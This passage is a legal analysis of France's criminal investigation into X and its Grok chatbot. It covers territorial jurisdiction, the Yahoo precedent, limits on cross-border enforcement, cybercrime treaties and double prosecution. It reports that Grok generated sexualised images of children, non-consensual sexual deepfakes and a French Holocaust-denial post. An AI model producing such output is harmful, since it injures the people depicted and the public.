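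In France, a judge places someone under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) by telling them that there is serious or consistent evidence of their involvement in an offence. News reports often translate the term as "preliminary charges", but the judges can still drop the case without a trial. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the judges could summon the suspects to place them under formal investigation, and could issue a warrant with the same effect if they failed to appear.

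The judges had apparently done neither by late August. On 28 August, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out the next week. No decision appears to have followed by early December.

X denies wrongdoing. In July 2025 it called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. After the search it called the allegations "baseless", and Musk called the search a "political attack". Hendrix thinks the denial is harder to sustain for Grok because so much of the relevant material was public. The public material helps prove what Grok generated, but it does not show who is criminally responsible for it.

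### Which allegations concern Grok

Beccuau listed nine alleged offences. Six concern X's handling of data, the operation of its systems, private correspondence and illicit transactions on the platform. The other three concern Grok's output, although the one about images of children also covers images that X's users posted without using Grok.

| Alleged offence | Connection with Grok | Most obvious link with France |
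|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of children, and distributing them or making them available as an organised group | Grok generated sexualised images of children at users' request | A child, a user or a viewer in France |
| Distributing sexual content that an algorithm generated, showing a person who did not consent | Grok generated the images and they appeared on X | The person shown lives in France, or people in France saw the image |
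| Denying crimes against humanity | Grok generated the Auschwitz post | The post was in French and addressed French readers |

### The two French articles

Article 113-2 of the French Penal Code applies French law to offences committed in France, and treats an offence as committed there if one of its constituent elements took place there. That element need not be the defendant's physical act, so the rule is broader than the American venue test, which depends on conduct. It also avoids much of the German argument about what qualifies as a result.

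The sexual deepfake offence consists of bringing a sexual deepfake to the attention of the public or another person. If Grok generates such an image in the United States and X shows it to someone in Lyon, a French prosecutor can argue that an essential part of the offence took place in Lyon, regardless of where the server is.

But the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, held in a 2016 defamation case that access from France does not by itself make online text published there. Something else has to connect the text with the country. The Auschwitz post has that connection because it was in French. The prosecutor would have had a much weaker case if Grok had written it in English for a user in Ohio, even though people in Paris could have found it.

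Article 113-2-1, which Parliament added in 2016, treats an offence as committed in France if someone commits or attempts it through an electronic network to the detriment of a person living in France or an organisation with its seat there. It covers all but the most minor class of offences, and no element of the offence has to occur in France. If a user in Seoul has Grok remove the clothes from a photograph of a woman who lives in Lyon and posts the result on X, her residence could bring the offence under French law before anyone in France has seen the picture.

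The article resembles the effects doctrine, but it requires an offence against an identifiable person or organisation, not just consequences for the country. It also differs from a rule based on the victim's nationality, because it protects a Korean student living in Paris but not a French citizen living in Seoul. New Jersey prosecutors needed a similar rule in *Auernheimer*, but the Sixth Amendment, which has no equivalent in France, would be an obstacle to such a rule for federal trials.

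Of the allegations, the deepfakes fit Article 113-2-1 best. The article is harder to apply to Holocaust denial, because a prosecutor would have to identify a resident or organisation that the denial harmed. It would also be of little use for a synthetic image that showed no real child. Article 113-2 is the better basis in both cases. Beccuau named neither article in her statement of 7 May, but referred more generally to the need for platforms to comply with the law "applicable on the national territory".

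The prosecutor could also allege complicity. French courts can generally apply French law to someone who assists from abroad if the main offence took place in France. If a user in Marseille distributed an illegal image, a French court could therefore try a person in California who had knowingly helped. Unlike an American conspiracy charge, complicity requires proof of knowing assistance in an actual offence, not just an agreement. A company that supplied a general tool without knowing about the user's crime would have a good defence.

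### Output is not release

None of the nine allegations concerns releasing Grok after a failed safety test or without adequate safeguards. The prosecutor has to connect the suspects with particular images, posts or transactions. Evidence about safeguards could still matter. X announced on 14 January 2026 that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but investigations found that the restriction did not fully work. If managers knew that and left the feature on, the prosecutor could use that knowledge to argue that they were complicit in later images. If they honestly believed that the restriction worked, the evidence about safeguards would help their defence.

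The allegation closest to a crime of supply is "administration of an online platform to enable illicit transactions". The conduct is running a service, so it continues while the service is open. But the operator must knowingly allow the transfer of plainly illegal goods, services or content. A developer that knows only that its model failed a test does not yet know of any such transfer.

The example company has produced no forbidden image and published no Holocaust denial, so French prosecutors could not simply reuse the charges from the Grok case. They might consider Article 223-1 of the Penal Code, which punishes anyone who directly exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by deliberately breaking a particular safety duty imposed by law or regulation. This is a concrete endangerment offence, like Germany's more serious drunk-driving crime, so a person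 in real danger in Paris could link the offence to France. Ignoring a compulsory test is good evidence of a deliberate breach, but a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon next year does not create an immediate risk to anyone. A French court might also refuse to treat an American testing requirement as the relevant duty.

If France created its own offence, Article 113-2 would probably cover the example company under a ban on providing access, but not under a ban on approving a release. Article 113-2-1 might not fill that gap, because no resident has been harmed. The prosecutor could argue that exposing Parisians to danger is already to their detriment, but the company would reply that the danger is too general to identify a victim. The article also covers attempts, but that does not settle the question, because the executives are not trying to hurt anyone.

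### The case against Yahoo's chief executive

France has prosecuted an American internet executive over a foreign website before. In 2000, people in France could view listings for Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. French anti-racism groups won a civil order requiring Yahoo to block French users from the auctions. Other campaigners, including an association of former Auschwitz prisoners, brought a criminal case against Timothy Koogle, Yahoo's chief executive at the time of the listings, accusing him of justifying war crimes and illegally exhibiting Nazi objects.

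In February 2002 the Paris criminal court decided that it could hear the case although Yahoo ran the auctions from the United States, because the pages were visible in France and the offences depended on showing something to the public. A year later the same court acquitted Koogle. It held that a person justifies war crimes only by praising them or at least presenting them favourably, and that allowing people to auction Nazi objects did neither. The Paris appeals court upheld the acquittal in 2005.

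The Yahoo case supports the Grok prosecutor on jurisdiction, particularly as the court did not have Article 113-2-1 to rely on. But it shows that the prosecution could fail even after establishing jurisdiction, because French law applied to Koogle and he still had not committed a French crime. The Auschwitz post is easier to attribute to Grok than the listings were to Yahoo, since Grok generated the post itself and Yahoo hosted other people's listings. This does not prove that Musk or Yaccarino intended the post, and Yaccarino had left X by July 2025, before Grok produced most of the material at issue.

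The decision on jurisdiction is weaker authority now than it was in 2002, because the Cour de cassation has since held that accessibility from France alone does not give French courts jurisdiction over online publication offences. The Grok prosecutor has better facts, since X has many French users and an office in Paris. The example company has French customers too, which would help a prosecutor show that it meant to serve France, but it has no office there to search.

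The Yahoo case also shows that a court order can be hard to enforce in another country. At Yahoo's request, a federal judge in California declared the French civil order unenforceable in the United States in 2001, citing the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Ninth Circuit set that ruling aside in 2006 and dismissed Yahoo's suit, though no majority agreed on a single reason. By then Yahoo had banned most Nazi memorabilia from its auctions, but it denied that the French order was the reason.

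### What French police can reach

Gendarmes could search X's Paris office but not xAI's offices in America, and prosecutors could call employees in Paris as witnesses. French procedure lets investigators use a computer in the searched premises to collect data stored elsewhere, but if they know the data are abroad, they must respect France's international commitments. A local office therefore helps the police even if nobody there chose how Grok would work, but it does not give them access to every server in Tennessee.

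For the rest, France needs American help, and the United States has reportedly refused it. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a two-page letter in which the US Justice Department rejected several French requests. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reports that the requests included efforts to compel interviews with Musk. American officials wrote that France was using criminal law to regulate "a public square" in a way that was contrary to the First Amendment.

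The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter and stressed the independence of the French judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but Sultan and Hummel also write that an xAI official thanked the Justice Department for rejecting the effort, so the refusal was probably real. The department has openly taken X's side in another European case. In September it applied to intervene against the European Commission's fine on the company (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

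Mutual assistance treaties usually let a state refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, so France cannot insist on American help. The American objection is strongest for Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment generally protects. It is weaker for sexual images of real children, which American law also prohibits, and for intimate deepfakes, whose publication Congress made a crime in 2025. The reported letter apparently addressed the investigation as a whole. France might get further with a request limited to conduct that both countries punish, but the American government could still refuse on political grounds.

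In March, French prosecutors told the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. Petrequin quotes the prosecutors as suggesting that this could be a crime. American authorities could investigate it using powers in the United States that France lacks, but they would be applying American law to a different allegation.

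Extradition is harder still. Under the treaty between France and the United States, the conduct generally has to be a serious crime in both countries. That requirement would block most of a request based on Holocaust denial. It would also protect the example company's executives if France made deploying an unsafe model a crime and the United States did not. Even when the conduct is a crime in both countries, the US Secretary of State makes the final decision on whether to surrender the person.

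French authorities can reach an executive more easily if he travels to France. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed at Le Bourget airport in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation for allegedly allowing crime on the service. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, doubts that Musk would have been treated the same way if he had come to Paris in April, because Durov is a French citizen while Musk has the backing of the American government. That is a reasonable political forecast, but French police may lawfully arrest foreigners in France as well as citizens, and Uren himself would not advise Musk to visit.

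If the judges issued a warrant, France could circulate it through the European arrest warrant system. Musk might then be arrested in Madrid or Berlin, as Carpenter might be in an American state that cooperates with Louisiana. Courts in the arresting country would still check the warrant. An Interpol alert would not oblige American police to arrest him. France can try him in his absence, but a prison sentence would have little practical effect while he stayed in the United States, and he could seek a new trial if France later took him into custody.

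Companies have more to lose, because a French court could fine them and France could collect the money from any assets they have there. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent, warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations around the world. That threat does not depend on American cooperation. The example company has no French office, so it could avoid French fines more easily than X, but its French customers' payments would still give it a reason to appear in court.

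French investigators could not enter a data centre in Ireland themselves. Ireland is in the EU but does not take part in the European Investigation Order, the EU's main system for asking another member state to search for or seize evidence, so the investigators would have to use an older form of cooperation.

### What the cybercrime conventions provide

France and the United States are both parties to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Article 22 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over the convention's offences when they occur in its territory or on its ships and aircraft, and in some cases when its nationals commit them abroad. Parties can opt out of every basis except territory. According to the official explanatory report, for example, a country should be able to prosecute someone outside its territory who attacks a computer inside it. The convention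 has no similar rule for an AI service that endangers people without attacking a computer.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, starts from the same territorial rule. Article 22 also lets members claim jurisdiction when the victim or offender is their national, or when the offence was against the state itself. The convention takes effect only after 40 ratifications. The United States did not sign it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, so the convention would not give France a new way to compel American help.

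Both treaties require members to criminalise making certain hacking tools available with the intent that someone use them to commit offences, but neither requires members to criminalise releasing an unsafe model. Under the Budapest Convention, the program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences. A model trained specifically to break into computers could meet that description. The example company's general-purpose model would not, even if it failed a cybersecurity test, and the company's executives do not intend anyone to use it for hacking.

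The treaties cover some of the alleged output more readily. Both include offences involving sexual images of children, and the UN convention also covers intimate images shared without consent. A separate protocol to the Budapest Convention deals with racist material and Holocaust denial online, but the United States has not joined it, so French and American law still differ on the Auschwitz post.

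Both conventions leave room for broader national rules such as Article 113-2-1. But the UN treaty expressly protects state sovereignty, and neither convention gives a country a general right to conduct searches in another's territory. The Budapest Convention lets investigators read public web pages anywhere, and obtain data stored in another member state if the person with lawful authority over the data agrees. A French officer could record Grok's public posts without asking the US government, but these provisions would not let the officer demand a copy of its weights from an American data centre.

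### When several countries prosecute

When France and the United States both have jurisdiction, the Budapest Convention requires them to consult "where appropriate" about which should prosecute. The UN convention calls for countries to consult to coordinate their actions once one learns that another is investigating the same conduct. Neither convention gives priority to the country with the company's headquarters, the servers or the most victims, or requires a prosecutor to give way.

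The bar on double punishment, *ne bis in idem*, gives the most protection inside the EU. A final French judgment would generally bar Germany from prosecuting the same executive for the same acts, as long as any penalty had been served, was being served or could no longer be enforced. While both cases were open, each country could continue, and the first final judgment would block the other case. If the French judgment concerned images of people in Lyon, German prosecutors might still argue that images of people in Munich were different acts.

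A trial in the United States gives a defendant much less protection in France. Article 113-9 of the Penal Code stops France from retrying someone whom a foreign court has finally judged, but only where French jurisdiction rests on the nationality of the offender or the victim. It does not cover offences committed in France. Article 113-2-1 therefore seems to remove this protection when it treats an online offence as committed in France, even if every physical act took place abroad.

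Protection against double prosecution is narrow, as the case of the oil trader Vitol shows. Vitol pleaded guilty in New York in 2007 over payments to Iraq under the UN's oil-for-food programme, and French prosecutors then pursued it over the same affair. A Paris court accepted its double prosecution argument, but the appeals court convicted it, and the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction in 2018. The American plea did not prevent a French trial because part of the offence had taken place in France.

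American law is no more protective when the French conviction comes first. The US Supreme Court treats separate governments as separate sovereigns, each of which can punish an offence against its own laws. It reaffirmed that rule in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), which concerned state and federal prosecutions for the same gun possession. After a French conviction, federal prosecutors could still charge the example company with an American crime. The federal government and California could also bring separate cases, unless a statute prevented it.

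Prosecutors sometimes avoid this by dividing a case. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by France, Britain and the United States, which coordinated their penalties. The US Justice Department also has a policy of encouraging its lawyers to consider what a company has already paid to foreign authorities. Such arrangements require governments to agree about the wrongdoing and be willing to share evidence. The dispute over Grok makes an arrangement unlikely in that case. A company that released an unsafe model could face the same problem if its home government had approved the launch.
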